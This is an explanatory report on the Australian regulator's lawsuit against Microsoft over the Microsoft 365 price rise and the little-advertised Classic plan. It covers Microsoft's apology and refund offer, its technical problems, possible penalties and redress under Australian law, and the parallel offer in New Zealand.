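As of early December 2026, there is no public report of a trial date, a settlement or a ruling. Australia's submission to the OECD in June called the case "current proceedings", and Maddocks still referred to a future decision when it described the defense in July. The allegations may have changed since the filing. When the ACCC published its concise statement, it said it would not upload further documents if the originals were amended.

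The ACCC's cases against the supermarkets Coles and Woolworths, both filed in September 2024, give a rough idea of how long a decision could take. The ACCC obtained its first judgment against Coles after 20 months and the one against Woolworths several months later. The court has left penalties to later hearings. At the pace of the Coles case, a first ruling on Microsoft would come around the middle of 2027. It could come sooner, because the parties agree on the text of the messages, or later if the ACCC has to prove what Microsoft's staff intended.

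## The apology and refund offer in Australia

Microsoft apologized to its Australian household subscribers on 6 November 2025, ten days after the ACCC sued it, and offered refunds to those who switched to the Classic plan. It posted a statement on its Asia-Pacific news site and began emailing subscribers the same day. It did not mention the ACCC or the lawsuit in the statement or the emails. No court had ordered the refunds, and Microsoft had not settled with the ACCC.

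### What Microsoft conceded

In the statement, Microsoft said that when it changed its prices in October 2024, it could have communicated the alternative Classic plan more clearly to all subscribers, "not just to those who opted to cancel their subscription". It also said that it had operated in Australia for more than 40 years on principles of trust and transparency, and that it "fell short of our standards here". The email to customers had a shorter, two-sentence apology, followed by the refund terms.

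Microsoft's most specific admission was that it had been clear about Classic only with people who cancelled, which is close to what the ACCC alleges about where customers could find the plan. Microsoft did not say that its messages were false or misleading, that it had left Classic out deliberately, or that anyone had paid more as a result. Throughout, it described the messages as less clear than they should have been, and a message can be unclear in that way without being misleading in the legal sense.

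In its email to customers, Microsoft said that its relationship with them was based on trust and transparency, and apologized for "falling short of our standards". The only failing it named was that it could have been clearer about the subscription options. Some press coverage made the apology sound more sweeping. *Millions in Refunds in Australia Over Expensive AI-Powered Office Subscriptions*, from the German technology site heise, reported that Microsoft told customers it had not acted in a trustworthy manner.

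The apology could still be awkward for Microsoft in court. In the email, Microsoft counted Classic among "the full range of Microsoft 365 subscription options". In its later defense, according to Maddocks's summary, it called Classic a retention offer that belonged in the cancellation flow. The ACCC can ask why a company would apologize to all its subscribers for not announcing a retention offer. Microsoft can answer that it wanted to keep its customers' goodwill, and that regretting a vague email doesn't mean it had a legal duty to write a better one. That answer is reasonable, but Microsoft did describe Classic in the email much as the ACCC does.

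### The terms of the refund

Microsoft's email, headed "Your Microsoft 365 Options", gave subscribers two choices. They could do nothing and stay on their current plan at the higher price, with Copilot and continuing feature updates but no refund. Alternatively, they could switch to Classic, return to the old price and receive a refund.

To qualify for the refund, subscribers had to have received the email and switch to Classic by 31 December 2025, about eight weeks after the offer opened. Microsoft promised to refund the price difference between the two plans, "starting from your first renewal date after 30 November 2024". It would process the refund within 30 days, to the payment method used for the subscription. Customers who wanted to keep Classic after switching had to leave auto-renewal on. Microsoft did not mention in the email that it would eventually discontinue Classic.

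The subscriber in the ACCC's example timeline renewed a yearly Personal plan for A$159 on 19 April 2025, and so had paid the higher price once. By switching to Classic in time, that subscriber would recover A$50, the difference from the Classic price of A$109. A Personal subscriber whom Microsoft charged A$16 on the 15th of each month from December 2024 to November 2025 had made twelve payments, each A$5 more than the Classic price, and would recover A$60. The equivalent amounts for a Family plan are A$40 for yearly billing and A$48 for monthly billing.

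In *Microsoft 365 Refunds*, Office Watch called the start date strange and suspected a trick to reduce the payments. It thought a fair refund would run from Microsoft's original announcement in late 2024, not from the customer's renewal date. But subscribers paid the old price until they renewed, so someone with a June renewal date had no overpayment to refund for the months between November and June. The start date of 30 November also matches when the first higher charges fell due.

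Reports appeared to differ on whether Microsoft would refund the whole price difference on a yearly payment or only a share of it. Office Watch expected a share, covering the months between the renewal and the switch, so a customer who renewed in June and switched in November would get back five months' worth, or about A$21 on a Personal plan. The Australian Associated Press report *Microsoft apologises for AI confusion offers refunds* described refunds "dating back to payments made after November 30, 2024", which suggests the whole amount.

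The few payments that customers have described support the more generous reading. In *I have not received my refund*, a thread on Microsoft's support forum, Edmondson (2025) wrote that her subscription used to renew in August. Microsoft approved her refund on 26 November, about three months into her subscription year, so a proportional refund would have been less than A$17. She eventually received A$50. Two other subscribers in the thread were waiting for the same amount. In *Microsoft 365 with Copilot*, an article about the offer on the Australian consumer technology site CyberShack, the editor told a reader that as far as he knew people were getting proportional amounts, but he gave no example.

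Customers who switched partway through a paid year may have done even better. One CyberShack reader quoted Microsoft's confirmation that his Family subscription would "convert" to Classic on a date in 2026, when he would be charged A$139. If his old plan ran until then, he would have kept Copilot for the rest of the year, and a full refund would have given him the more expensive plan at the old price. When he wrote, he had not yet received any money and feared that by a refund Microsoft meant only the lower price at his next renewal.

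Office Watch also wrongly accused Microsoft of quoting only monthly prices to make the sums look smaller. Microsoft had published the version of the email for monthly subscribers, and noted that it tailored the emails to each customer's plan. The copy that a yearly Family subscriber posted in *Is the email I received genuine from Microsoft* (Pallari, 2025) lists the prices as A$179 and A$139 a year.

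### The most the offer could have cost

Microsoft has not said how much it expected to pay in refunds, but the published prices give a rough upper limit. About 2.7 million Australians received the first email about the price rise. The table shows what the refunds would have cost if all of them had switched in time and had the same plan and billing.

| Plan and billing | Payments at the higher price | Refund per subscriber | Total for 2.7 million |
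|---|---|---|---|
| Family, yearly | 1 | A$40 | A$108 million |
| Personal, yearly | 1 | A$50 | A$135 million |
| Family, monthly | 12 | A$48 | A$130 million |
| Personal, monthly | 12 | A$60 | A$162 million |

For a single yearly renewal, the offer's maximum cost is between A$108 million and A$135 million, depending on how many subscribers had each plan. Microsoft has not published that split, or the share of customers who pay by the month. The calculation assumes that all 2.7 million were still subscribers in November 2025, that all of them qualified, and that none had already switched to Classic. It also leaves out people who renewed in both December 2024 and December 2025 before switching. They had paid the higher yearly price twice and could have claimed twice as much under the email's terms.

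Press reports gave a higher figure of A$175 million. *Microsoft in damage control over Copilot bundling bungle*, from the Australian technology news site iTnews, said Microsoft could reportedly have to repay "up to" that amount if a large portion of its customers went back to Classic. heise attributes the figure to a calculation by the Australian Financial Review but gives it as the minimum Microsoft might pay. "Up to" makes more sense, because the cost depended on how many people switched and could have been close to nothing.

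A$175 million looks high, even as a maximum. It comes to about A$65 for each of 2.7 million people, which is the refund for a Personal subscriber who had made thirteen monthly payments, the most possible between the start date and the deadline. The newspaper may have assumed more subscribers than the ACCC did, since A$50 each for 3.5 million people would also come to A$175 million. According to heise, the newspaper based its estimate on the 45 per cent increase and noted that Family prices had risen too. Neither heise nor iTnews gives the rest of the calculation.

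The actual cost was almost certainly much lower than any of these figures, because customers rarely all take up an offer that requires them to act. If one in ten of the 2.7 million had switched, the refunds for a single yearly renewal would have totalled A$11 million to A$14 million. For comparison, Maddocks puts the Australian subsidiary's revenue at about A$9.2 billion in the year to June 2025. Microsoft would also lose A$40 or A$50 a year from each yearly subscriber who stayed on Classic, for as long as it kept the plan.

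### Who received nothing

People who stayed on the plan with Copilot received nothing, whatever their reason for staying. Some chose to keep it. One CyberShack reader calculated that his Family plan cost A$3.33 a month more than Classic, which he thought was not much for a product with full support. Microsoft's email had left him unsure whether Classic would get new features, and he decided to stay after the site's editor told him it would not. Others may have overlooked the email or put it aside until after the deadline.

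Former subscribers also could not claim the refund, because it depended on switching from one plan to the other. Some had cancelled to avoid the higher price and so had nothing to recover, although they had lost a subscription they might have kept at the old price. Others had left after paying the higher price for a year, and had paid the same extra A$40 or A$50 as everyone else.

The terms also seem to exclude subscribers who had found Classic without Microsoft's help. A monthly subscriber who paid A$16 a month from December to March and then discovered Classic through Reddit had overpaid A$20, but was already on Classic in November and so could not switch to it. Microsoft may have dealt with such customers separately, but it did not provide for them in the published email.

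Refunds also depended on how people had bought their subscription. CyberShack reported that Microsoft gave no refunds to customers who had bought through a shop or another online seller, and a reader who subscribed through Apple's App Store expected to get nothing. Some customers may not have received the email. In Adrian's (2025) support thread, *Received an email about possibly changing account from 'Microsoft 365 Personal'*, another Australian explained the background to the offer and said she had not received her email. The published terms gave such people no way to apply.

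### Whether the refund matched the loss

For customers who accepted it, the refund was a good remedy. It covered the full difference in price, and they did not have to prove that the October 2024 messages had misled them. They also got it quickly. Edmondson had her A$50 by January 2026, well before any ruling in the lawsuit. The offer also let people who had renewed at the higher price switch to Classic, which Microsoft had reportedly not allowed before.

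There is also a good argument for paying only those who switched. The ACCC complains that subscribers could not make an informed choice. Some would have chosen Copilot at A$159 even if they had known about Classic, so they lost no money. Asking subscribers to choose again, with both options in front of them, gave Microsoft a simple way to separate this group from those who would have preferred the cheaper plan.

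The weakness of this test is that Microsoft asked the question up to a year late. A subscriber who would have refused Copilot in December 2024 might have grown used to it by the following November, or might not want to change plans again. An honest comparison at the time would have saved that person A$50, which they could now recover only by giving up Copilot. A subscriber who had been glad of Copilot all year and then tired of it could get the whole difference back.

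Microsoft had moved subscribers to the higher price in 2024 unless they acted, and its 2025 offer also left them there unless they acted. The second email was much fairer because it named the alternative. But people who ignore messages about their subscriptions were likely to ignore this one too, and they probably make up much of the group that never learned of Classic. Many others would not have thought A$40 or A$50 worth the effort, even without the technical problems described below.

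Accepting the offer was also less attractive than it first appeared, because Classic had a limited future. A household that expected to use Office for many years could reasonably decline, even if it had not been content to pay more in 2024.

Microsoft could have avoided most of these problems by crediting the difference to everyone who had paid the higher price, or by letting customers keep Copilot and still claim a refund for the first year. Either option would have cost far more and compensated some people who had lost nothing. The actual offer was generous to people who disliked Copilot enough to act, but did little for those who had paid the higher price without noticing. Italy's competition authority has since rejected a different remedy that Microsoft proposed there.

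### Wrong links and refused switches

The offer had problems from the first day. Readers told Office Watch that Microsoft's Australian site froze when they pressed the button to switch, or showed a page saying it was busy. Some Family subscribers could switch only to the Personal version of Classic, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft apologizes to 2.7 million misled users for hiding subscription options*. That was of little use to a household sharing a subscription. CX Today's *Microsoft’s Refund Glitch Deepens Customer Trust Challenge Amid Australian Legal Action* credits these complaints to The Sydney Morning Herald, where one customer called the episode "an epic fail by Microsoft".

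A Microsoft spokesperson acknowledged that "some subscribers eligible for the refund received an incorrect link", apologized, and said the company was fixing the problem. Microsoft did not say how many people were affected. By the next day it had sent a revised link, but a reader quoted in iTnews' *M365 portal buckling as demand for Copilot refunds soar* found that the link led to a general Microsoft 365 page and that their account still showed no way to move to Classic. Another reader reported that Microsoft had refused to switch a Family plan and told them to call during US business hours. Microsoft told iTnews that waiting times had been longer than it expected but that requests had since subsided.

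On 8 November, Microsoft sent at least some subscribers another email, headed "Correction – Your Microsoft 365 Options". On 28 November, three weeks after the offer opened, Bishop (2025) reported on the support forum, in *Can’t use ‘Correction’*, that the link in the email led to a message that she was "not eligible for this offer". Her account page did not list Classic. A support agent suggested trying again in 24 hours, or cancelling and subscribing again. On 2 December a second subscriber reported the same message, and a third said he had spent half an hour persuading technical support to send him a new link, which had not arrived.

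Several customers who had received Microsoft's apology for showing Classic only to people who were cancelling still had to start cancelling to get it. Bruce D (2025), in *I received an e-mail offering 365 Family Classic option but cannot switch*, asked for help on 12 November, and a volunteer adviser told him to try cancelling his subscription. He did, and Microsoft then offered him Classic. Another adviser suggested the same to Bishop, saying that most people found this method worked.

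This workaround carried some risk for people who went too far in the cancellation process. Bishop posted in the thread again on 3 December, advising others to hold off on cancelling if they could. Although her subscription had months left, she now saw a reminder to subscribe whenever she opened an Office program, and Excel had lost some functions. She did not say exactly which steps she had taken, and the cause may have been something else.

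The email also made some recipients suspicious, because it contained an unexpected offer of money and a link to click, but no mention of the lawsuit that would have explained the offer. Adrian ignored the links and went to his account settings instead. When he could not find Classic there, he began to think the email was a scam. Pallari asked whether the email was genuine and whether Microsoft had overcharged her, since she had always paid A$139 and the price was now A$179. She had apparently paid the increase without knowing the reason for it, although Microsoft had announced it a year earlier.

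### Late payments

Some people who managed to switch waited a long time for their money. Microsoft told Edmondson on 26 November that it had approved her refund, but she had not received it by 21 December. On 11 January a Microsoft representative told her that it was still working on the refund and gave her a free month's subscription. She reported on 23 January that the A$50 had arrived, 58 days after the approval and almost twice the 30 days stated in the email.

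Two others in her thread were still waiting in early January. One had contacted Microsoft ten times and had been told both that the refund had been sent and that it had not yet been processed. The other learned, after two phone calls and a chatbot session, that she would get an A$50 gift card instead, although the email had promised a refund to the original payment method. In a separate thread, *switching Microsoft office plans* (troy, 2025), a Family subscriber wrote on 8 December that his refund had not arrived, although Microsoft had told him on 27 November that it had been processed. The refund was not yet late under the terms of the offer, and a volunteer suggested that his bank might be slow to show it.

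These complaints show that the faults lasted well beyond the first day and that at least one payment was very late. But they cannot show how common either problem was, because they come from a handful of people on forums where customers go when something has gone wrong.

### Reactions and take-up

The ACCC welcomed the offer but continued its lawsuit. In a statement quoted by Office Watch, ACCC chair Gina Cass-Gottlieb said the offer "does not arise from a settlement of the ACCC's court action". The regulator was still seeking penalties, orders against repeating the conduct, formal findings that Microsoft had broken the law, its legal costs, and "effective consumer redress". The request for redress suggests that the ACCC did not regard Microsoft's refunds as sufficient, but Cass-Gottlieb declined to comment further while the case was before the court.

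Microsoft's offer covered only part of one of the remedies the ACCC was seeking. In its announcement of the case, *Microsoft in court for allegedly misleading millions of Australians over Microsoft 365*, the ACCC had asked for redress for all subscribers affected by the alleged conduct, and said it believed many would have chosen Classic if they had known about it. Microsoft was paying only those who chose Classic now. iTnews noted that under Federal Court rules a defendant can do better on legal costs if it tries to avoid a trial, for example by offering to settle on terms close to what the other side wants. However, Microsoft had made its offer to customers, not to the ACCC. The court would decide separately how far the refunds might reduce a penalty.

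Australian consumer organizations appear to have said little or nothing in public about the offer. The technology press was divided. CyberShack called it a "pretty weak mea culpa". Office Watch, usually a harsh critic of Microsoft, found few traps in the terms and described the offer as a fairly complete reversal, though it stressed that the lawsuit had forced Microsoft to act. It also asked why subscribers elsewhere, who had received similar messages about the price rise, were not getting the same offer.

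Microsoft's remarks about long waiting times the day after the announcement suggested that demand was high, at least briefly. iTnews reported then that nobody knew how many customers could claim or how many would. Neither Microsoft nor the ACCC appears to have since published how many people switched, how many received refunds, or how much Microsoft paid in total.

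## The penalties and compensation an Australian court could order

If Microsoft loses, it will owe more than the refunds it has already paid. The ACCC has asked the Federal Court for five kinds of order.

| Order | What it would do |
|---|---|
| Declarations | State formally that Microsoft broke the law, and how |
| Injunctions | Forbid Microsoft to repeat the conduct |
| Penalties | Make Microsoft pay a sum to the Australian government |
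| Redress | Give refunds or other relief to affected subscribers |
| Costs | Make Microsoft pay some or all of the ACCC's legal expenses |

A declaration costs a company nothing in itself, but it could increase the penalty for a later breach because the court must consider any record of similar conduct. An injunction would mainly affect how Microsoft announces future price rises, since it has already closed Classic to new subscribers in Australia. The court can grant an injunction even if Microsoft shows no sign of repeating the conduct. If the ACCC requests it, the court can also order a company to train its staff or publish a corrective notice, although the ACCC did not list these orders when it announced the case.

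### How the maximum penalty works

Under the Australian Consumer Law, a schedule to the *Competition and Consumer Act 2010* (Federal Register of Legislation, 2025), the maximum penalty for each breach is the greater of A$50 million and three times the benefit the company gained. If the court cannot value that benefit, the maximum is the greater of A$50 million and 30 per cent of the company's "adjusted turnover" during the "breach turnover period".

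Parliament has since doubled the fixed amount to A$100 million. The law firm Johnson Winter Slattery (2026) notes that the change took effect on 28 March 2026 and is not retrospective. The ACCC had filed its case five months earlier, so the older A$50 million amount applies to the conduct it alleged.

The benefit includes anything the company and its related companies obtained, directly or indirectly, that is "reasonably attributable" to the breach. In *Australian Competition and Consumer Commission v Emma Sleep GmbH (Penalty)*, a Federal Court ruling on a mattress seller, Hill (2026) said the benefit means the money received, with no deduction for costs. For Microsoft, the natural measure is the extra A$40 or A$50 that a yearly subscriber paid, because a subscriber who knew about the Classic plan would probably still have paid for it. The ACCC might argue for the whole renewal payment.

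Adjusted turnover is the value of everything the company and its related companies supplied during the period, excluding sales to one another, supplies unconnected with Australia and some other items. Microsoft's sales in the United States would therefore not count. In a draft of the current rules, the Australian Treasury (2022) started the breach turnover period at the beginning of the month in which the conduct began. According to the Kluwer Competition Law Blog's *The Australian Government ramps up penalties for competition and consumer law breaches* (2022), the period would last at least 12 months.

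Suppose the court found that the first email led one million subscribers to each pay an extra A$50 over a year. Microsoft's benefit would be A$50 million. The maximum penalty would be three times that, A$150 million, because this exceeds the fixed amount. The table compares this with two other hypothetical findings. It uses A$9.2 billion, Maddocks' figure for the Australian subsidiary's yearly revenue, as a stand-in for turnover as the law defines it.

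| Hypothetical finding | Calculation | Maximum for the breach |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit of A$10 million | 3 × A$10 million = A$30 million, less than the fixed amount | A$50 million |
| Benefit of A$50 million | 3 × A$50 million | A$150 million |
| Benefit impossible to value, turnover of A$9.2 billion | 30% × A$9.2 billion | A$2.76 billion |

The maximum penalty is far higher when the court cannot value the benefit Microsoft gained. Microsoft therefore has a reason to help the court calculate that benefit, even though doing so means conceding that some subscribers paid more because of its messages.

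Press reports have often reduced this formula to a fine of 30 per cent of revenue. Maruccia wrote in *Microsoft apologizes for upselling Copilot bundles, offers refunds to millions of users*, on the technology site TechSpot, that the lawsuit could cost Microsoft "up to 30 percent of its revenue" from the period of the breach. That percentage applies only if the court cannot value the benefit, and only to turnover connected with Australia. Even then, it sets only the maximum penalty.

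### How courts choose an amount

The maximum applies to each breach, and a mass email can produce millions of breaches. Emma Sleep's Australian company admitted a separate breach every time a consumer viewed its misleading advertising. If the court counted each of 2.7 million emails as a breach, at A$50 million each, Microsoft's theoretical maximum would be A$135 trillion.

Courts avoid such results by grouping closely related breaches into a "course of conduct", so that they do not punish a company twice for essentially the same thing. Justice Hill put Emma Sleep's breaches into two groups, false discounts and false deadlines. In Microsoft's case the court might treat each of the three messages as a group, or the whole price-rise campaign as one. The statute also allows only one penalty for the same conduct, so Microsoft would not pay three times for an email that breached three paragraphs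 of section 29. But grouping does not cap the total, and a court can decline to group breaches if the resulting penalty would be too small for their seriousness.

The main purpose of a penalty is deterrence. It must be large enough that neither the company nor its competitors would see it as an acceptable cost of doing business, but not so large that it is oppressive. Within those limits, the judge considers how many people the conduct affected, how long it lasted, what harm it did, whether senior managers were involved and whether the company cooperated. A large company such as Microsoft generally needs a larger penalty to deter it.

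Deliberate breaches also attract higher penalties. The ACCC alleges that Microsoft hid Classic on purpose, but proving a deliberate sales strategy would not be enough to show a deliberate breach. In the Emma Sleep case, Justice Hill distinguished intending to do something from knowing that it might be unlawful, and saw nothing wrong in itself with trying to increase revenue. But Emma Sleep's managers had reason to doubt their advertising was legal, and this counted against the company. A rival, Koala, had warned it twice in late 2021, and 22 customers had complained. One manager had suggested weighing "how big is the fine" against the extra sales. The advertising continued until March 2023, and the judge found that the company had at the very least "turned a blind eye" to the law.

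The ACCC would want similar evidence about Microsoft. Customers had been complaining online about the emails since January 2025. If staff passed those complaints to the people responsible for the emails, Microsoft would find it harder to explain why the reminders it sent in April still left Classic out. Online complaints are weaker evidence than a lawyer's letter from a competitor, though, and Microsoft may have had legal advice that its notices were adequate. Emma Sleep produced no record of such advice, which the judge considered significant.

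### The Emma Sleep penalty and its parent company

Emma Sleep advertised mattresses and other products at a discount from prices it had never, or almost never, charged. It also used countdown timers that reset when they reached zero. This lasted almost 33 months and covered nearly 244,000 sales worth about A$134.5 million. The ACCC asked for A$36 million in penalties and the company proposed A$2 million. On 24 April 2026 Justice Hill ordered A$15 million in penalties, split equally between an Australian company and a Philippine one that effectively ran the Australian business.

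Neither company had much money. The Australian one had made a profit of only about A$175,000 over five years, and an accountant hired by Emma Sleep concluded that it could not afford any penalty. The judge nevertheless took into account the resources of their German parent, Emma Sleep GmbH. Having a rich parent is not enough to justify this, but Emma Sleep GmbH had also shared directors with the Philippine company, guided the Australian business and lent it money. The judge considered these links sufficient, even though he had earlier found that the parent was not liable for the advertising. He treated the group's ultimate owner, Franz Haniel, differently because there was no evidence that its directors had advised the Australian business.

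This reasoning limits what Microsoft could gain by having the case against one of its companies dismissed. The ACCC is suing the American parent directly, so if the court found the parent liable, it would consider the parent's own size. If it found only the Australian subsidiary liable, the ACCC could still ask it to consider the parent's resources because the parent prepared the messages. The ruling matters less for Microsoft than for a group with a poor local company, since Microsoft's Australian subsidiary is already large, with A$9.2 billion in yearly revenue.

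### Penalties in comparable cases

Justice Hill compared Emma Sleep with several earlier cases, including those of the travel sites Webjet and Trivago. The penalty against the phone company Optus, which the ACCC (2025) reported in an October 2025 statement to the Australian Senate, is at the top of the recent range.

| Company and year of penalty | Conduct | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Webjet, 2025 | Failed to disclose booking fees over five years | A$9 million |
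| Emma Sleep, 2026 | Advertised false discounts and deadlines | A$15 million |
| Trivago, 2022 | Misled consumers, who lost around A$30 million | A$44.7 million |
| Optus, 2025 | Used unconscionable methods to sell phones and contracts to hundreds of people | A$100 million |

Trivago is probably the closest of these to Microsoft, as a large international company whose conduct had a measurable cost to consumers, but that conduct dates from 2016 to 2019, when maximum penalties were much lower. The court imposed a higher penalty on Optus, but for a more serious kind of wrongdoing than the ACCC alleges against Microsoft. Many of the affected Optus customers were First Nations Australians from regional and remote areas.

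A penalty of tens of millions of dollars, or perhaps somewhat more than A$100 million, would be consistent with these cases, but one in the billions would not. In the year to June 2025, courts imposed a total of A$181.35 million in penalties and fines across all the ACCC's consumer, fair trading and competition cases.

The supermarket cases may soon be a better guide to what a very large company should pay. As of early December 2026, the court has not set a penalty for Coles or Woolworths. Allan Fels, a former ACCC chair, expects those decisions in 2027 (Fels, 2026, *Woolworths misled shoppers. Hundreds of millions in fines could be next*). After the Woolworths ruling on 4 December, ACCC chair Gina Cass-Gottlieb said the regulator would seek penalties too large to be viewed as "the cost of doing business" (The Straits Times, *Australian supermarket Woolworths misled consumers over discounts,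 court finds*).

Even those penalties may understate Microsoft's risk. The National Law Review's *Discount Or Deception?* dates the Coles conduct from February 2022 to May 2023. The fixed maximum was A$10 million until 10 November 2022, so part of that conduct falls under the lower maximum. All of Microsoft's alleged conduct came after the increase.

### What the apology and refunds could change

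Courts treat remorse and efforts to fix the problem as reasons to reduce a penalty. Webjet's A$9 million penalty reflected its cooperation, contrition and the corrective steps it had already taken, although Webjet had also agreed the amount with the ACCC. Emma Sleep had expressed no contrition, which the judge counted against it.

Microsoft can cite its public apology and its refunds of the full price difference to customers who switched. The court must consider the loss customers suffered, which the refunds reduced. How much credit Microsoft deserves depends partly on how many people it refunded. It has not published that number but would have good reason to give it to the court.

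Microsoft's position is weaker because it acted only after the ACCC had investigated and sued. Justice Hill contrasted Emma Sleep with the Commonwealth Bank, which had discovered its own breach, reported it to the regulator and set up a program to put it right. Microsoft has admitted most of the facts but still denies breaking the law, so it could miss out on the discount that companies usually receive for admitting liability. Emma Sleep's Australian company received such a discount, while the Philippine one, which had only helped to agree the facts, received little credit.

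Microsoft's apology and refunds would not prevent the court from finding a breach if its messages misled subscribers when it sent them. The refunds may not lower the maximum penalty either, because the formula refers to the benefit a company has "obtained", which could include money it later gave back.

### Refunds for customers who missed the offer

If the regulator asks, a court can order redress for people who have taken no part in a lawsuit. The ACCC has asked for this, and subscribers do not need to join the case. The court has to find that the conduct caused, or was likely to cause, a group of people to lose money. It does not have to identify each member of the group or make a finding about the nature of their losses.

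The court cannot award damages in this way, but it can order Microsoft to refund money or provide free services. It can also backdate changes to a contract, which might allow it to treat subscribers as having been on Classic since their first renewal at the higher price. These orders could help people Microsoft's offer left out, including those who overlooked the email and former subscribers who had paid the increase. Someone who accepts the redress cannot then sue for the same loss.

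Microsoft is likely to object that most of these people could have accepted its refund offer. The statute allows the court to consider what both the company and its customers have done since the breach, and Microsoft could argue that anyone who ignored the offer had decided to keep Copilot. That is a fair point about subscribers who read the email and could switch without trouble, but it does not apply to people who never received the email, or who tried to switch and could not.

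Establishing who would have chosen Classic will be difficult. The ACCC believes that "many" subscribers would have, and courts are willing to draw such conclusions without questioning each customer. Reckitt Benckiser sold painkillers labelled for particular kinds of pain at about twice the price of an equally effective ordinary painkiller. The Full Federal Court inferred that the packaging had led people to buy them, since they had no other rational reason to pay double. But Microsoft's subscribers did get Copilot for the higher price, so the court could infer that a substantial number would have refused it, but could hardly assume that all of them would.

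Microsoft's records could reduce the uncertainty. They may show how many people chose Classic when offered it while cancelling, though people who had begun to cancel were more likely than others to want a cheaper plan. Records of AI credits would be more useful, if Microsoft kept them for each account. A subscriber who never used a credit probably would not have paid A$50 a year for Copilot, but one who did use credits might still have preferred the old price.

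The court could deal with the remaining doubt by ordering partial refunds, since the statute allows redress "in whole or in part". If the evidence suggested that 40 per cent of yearly Personal subscribers would have chosen Classic, refunding A$20 to every yearly Personal subscriber would cost Microsoft the same as refunding A$50 to each person in that 40 per cent. Some people who had lost nothing would be paid, and the others would get less than they had lost, but nobody would have to prove that they would have chosen Classic had they known about it. Refunding A$20 to each of the 2.7 million people who received the first email would cost A$54 million, more than Trivago's penalty.

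Subscribers can also sue Microsoft themselves within six years of their loss, but few people would go to court alone over A$50. A class action would spread the legal costs among them, and shoppers have already brought one against Coles alongside the ACCC's case.

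## New Zealand's refund offer and private claims in North America

On the day Microsoft apologized in Australia, it made almost the same apology and refund offer in New Zealand, where the regulator had decided months earlier not to investigate. Microsoft does not appear to have offered refunds to subscribers in the United States or Canada. Lawyers there are trying to recover the money through arbitration in the United States and a proposed class action in Quebec.

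### Consumer NZ's advice on avoiding the increase

New Zealand was one of the six test markets, so its prices rose when Australia's did. The annual price of Microsoft 365 Personal rose 39 per cent, from NZ$129 to NZ$179. The Family plan rose 28 per cent, from NZ$179 to NZ$229, according to interest.co.nz's *Refund and apology for Kiwi Microsoft 365 subscribers*. The monthly price of each plan rose by NZ$5.

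On 29 November 2024, about when the first higher charges fell due, Consumer NZ told the public how to avoid the increase, after a tip from a member. Gelling (2024) wrote in *You don’t have to pay the Microsoft 365 price increase* that customers had to "pretend to cancel". Once they selected "Cancel subscription", Microsoft showed them their current plan, the Classic plan and the storage-only Basic plan. Gelling warned readers not to press "I don't want my subscription" at the bottom of that page, because they could lose access to their stored files until they subscribed again. Some readers could not get Classic and did not know why.

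Consumer NZ published this advice, with a screenshot of the Classic option, seven weeks before Microsoft called the plans "new" in January 2025, which suggests Microsoft was already offering Classic in New Zealand by then. This does not prove what Australians saw in November 2024, but it would be odd if Microsoft had used different cancellation screens in two neighboring countries that were part of the same test.

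Consumer NZ also tried to get Classic as a new customer. It bought one month of Personal at the higher price, immediately began to cancel, and was able to move to Classic at the old price, although Microsoft describes Classic in court as a legacy product.

### The Commerce Commission's letter to Microsoft

In January 2025, Consumer NZ complained to the Commerce Commission, which enforces New Zealand's Fair Trading Act. It argued that Microsoft's conduct was potentially misleading under the Act because the company had moved everyone to a more expensive plan without saying that the existing one was still available. *Microsoft accused of unfair trading in NZ* (Scherer, 2025) reported the complaint on 13 January, more than nine months before the ACCC sued.

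The commission replied in April that it had written to Microsoft's New Zealand company about the complaints, "reminding them of their obligations under the Fair Trading Act", and did not intend to investigate further at that stage (Gelling, 2025, *Microsoft 365 price hike was misleading, alleges Australian regulator*). Consumer NZ was still hearing from its members in late October, and understood from them that Microsoft had not changed how it told customers about their options.

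interest.co.nz cited a report in The New Zealand Herald that the Commerce Commission had sent Microsoft a "warning letter", but the letter was probably not a formal warning. The commission's *Official Information Act request 25.028* (2025), a reply to a member of the public, lists its enforcement against manipulative website design in the year to June 2025, and Microsoft is not on the list. The reply mentions a lawsuit against the meal-kit company HelloFresh over its subscriptions, a warning to the online retailer Dick Smith for slipping subscriptions into shopping carts, and milder steps such as a letter of advice to the operator of Uber One about the fine print of its subscription. The commission may, however, have filed the Microsoft letter under another heading.

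The Commerce Commission does not seem to have publicly explained its decision on Microsoft, even though it had made illegal online sales conduct a priority that year. The number of complaints may have been a factor. The commission recorded 339 concerns about manipulative design that year, only 20 of them in the category that includes software. The ACCC, by contrast, said it had drawn on a significant number of consumer reports.

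There is no public sign that the commission has since reopened the matter or gone to court. In July 2026, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the United Kingdom's consumer regulator, announced its own investigation and named the Australian and Italian authorities as the others looking into Microsoft's renewal notices.

### How the New Zealand refund compared

Microsoft (2025) posted an apology for New Zealand on 6 November. It is almost the same as the Australian one, with changes mainly to the country's name, the prices and the number of years the company has operated there ("more than 35" instead of 40).

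The refund terms were also the same, including the deadline of 31 December 2025. The table shows how much a subscriber in each country could recover after one yearly renewal or twelve monthly payments at the higher price.

| Plan and billing | New Zealand | Australia |
|---|---|---|
| Personal, yearly | NZ$50 | A$50 |
| Personal, monthly | NZ$60 | A$60 |
| Family, yearly | NZ$50 | A$40 |
| Family, monthly | NZ$60 | A$48 |

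New Zealanders had at least some of the same technical problems. One reader of interest.co.nz commented that the email he received referred only to the Australian plan and that the button for switching did not work. Microsoft had restricted each offer to subscribers in that country, so a New Zealander who received such an email could reasonably have wondered whether the offer applied to him.

The Australian lawsuit very likely explains the timing of Microsoft's apology. Microsoft had known of the New Zealand complaints since at least April 2025 and had changed nothing, according to reports from Consumer NZ's members. It then apologized in both countries ten days after the ACCC sued. New Zealand subscribers therefore benefited from a case that their own regulator had not contributed to.

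New Zealanders who missed the deadline are worse off than Australians. The Federal Court could still order redress for Australians whom the offer left out. New Zealand has no equivalent case, so customers there depended entirely on the terms Microsoft chose.

Subscribers in the other four test markets, Malaysia, Singapore, Taiwan and Thailand, seem to have received no offer. TechRadar's *Microsoft apologizes to 365 users over confusing software tiers* found it unclear whether Microsoft would do anything for them, and no later report suggests that it did.

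### American prices and one customer's renewal

In the United States, the yearly price of Personal rose from $69.99 to $99.99. The monthly price rose from $6.99 to $9.99 for Personal and from $9.99 to $12.99 for Family, according to Windows Latest's *Microsoft could lose 10% of global revenue over Copilot price hike* (2026). When Microsoft apologized in Australia and New Zealand, Neowin's *Microsoft publicly apologizes for confusing customers about M365 price hikes, offers refunds* said customers elsewhere had faced the same tactics and might or might not get the same concession. More than a year later, Microsoft has announced no refund for Americans.

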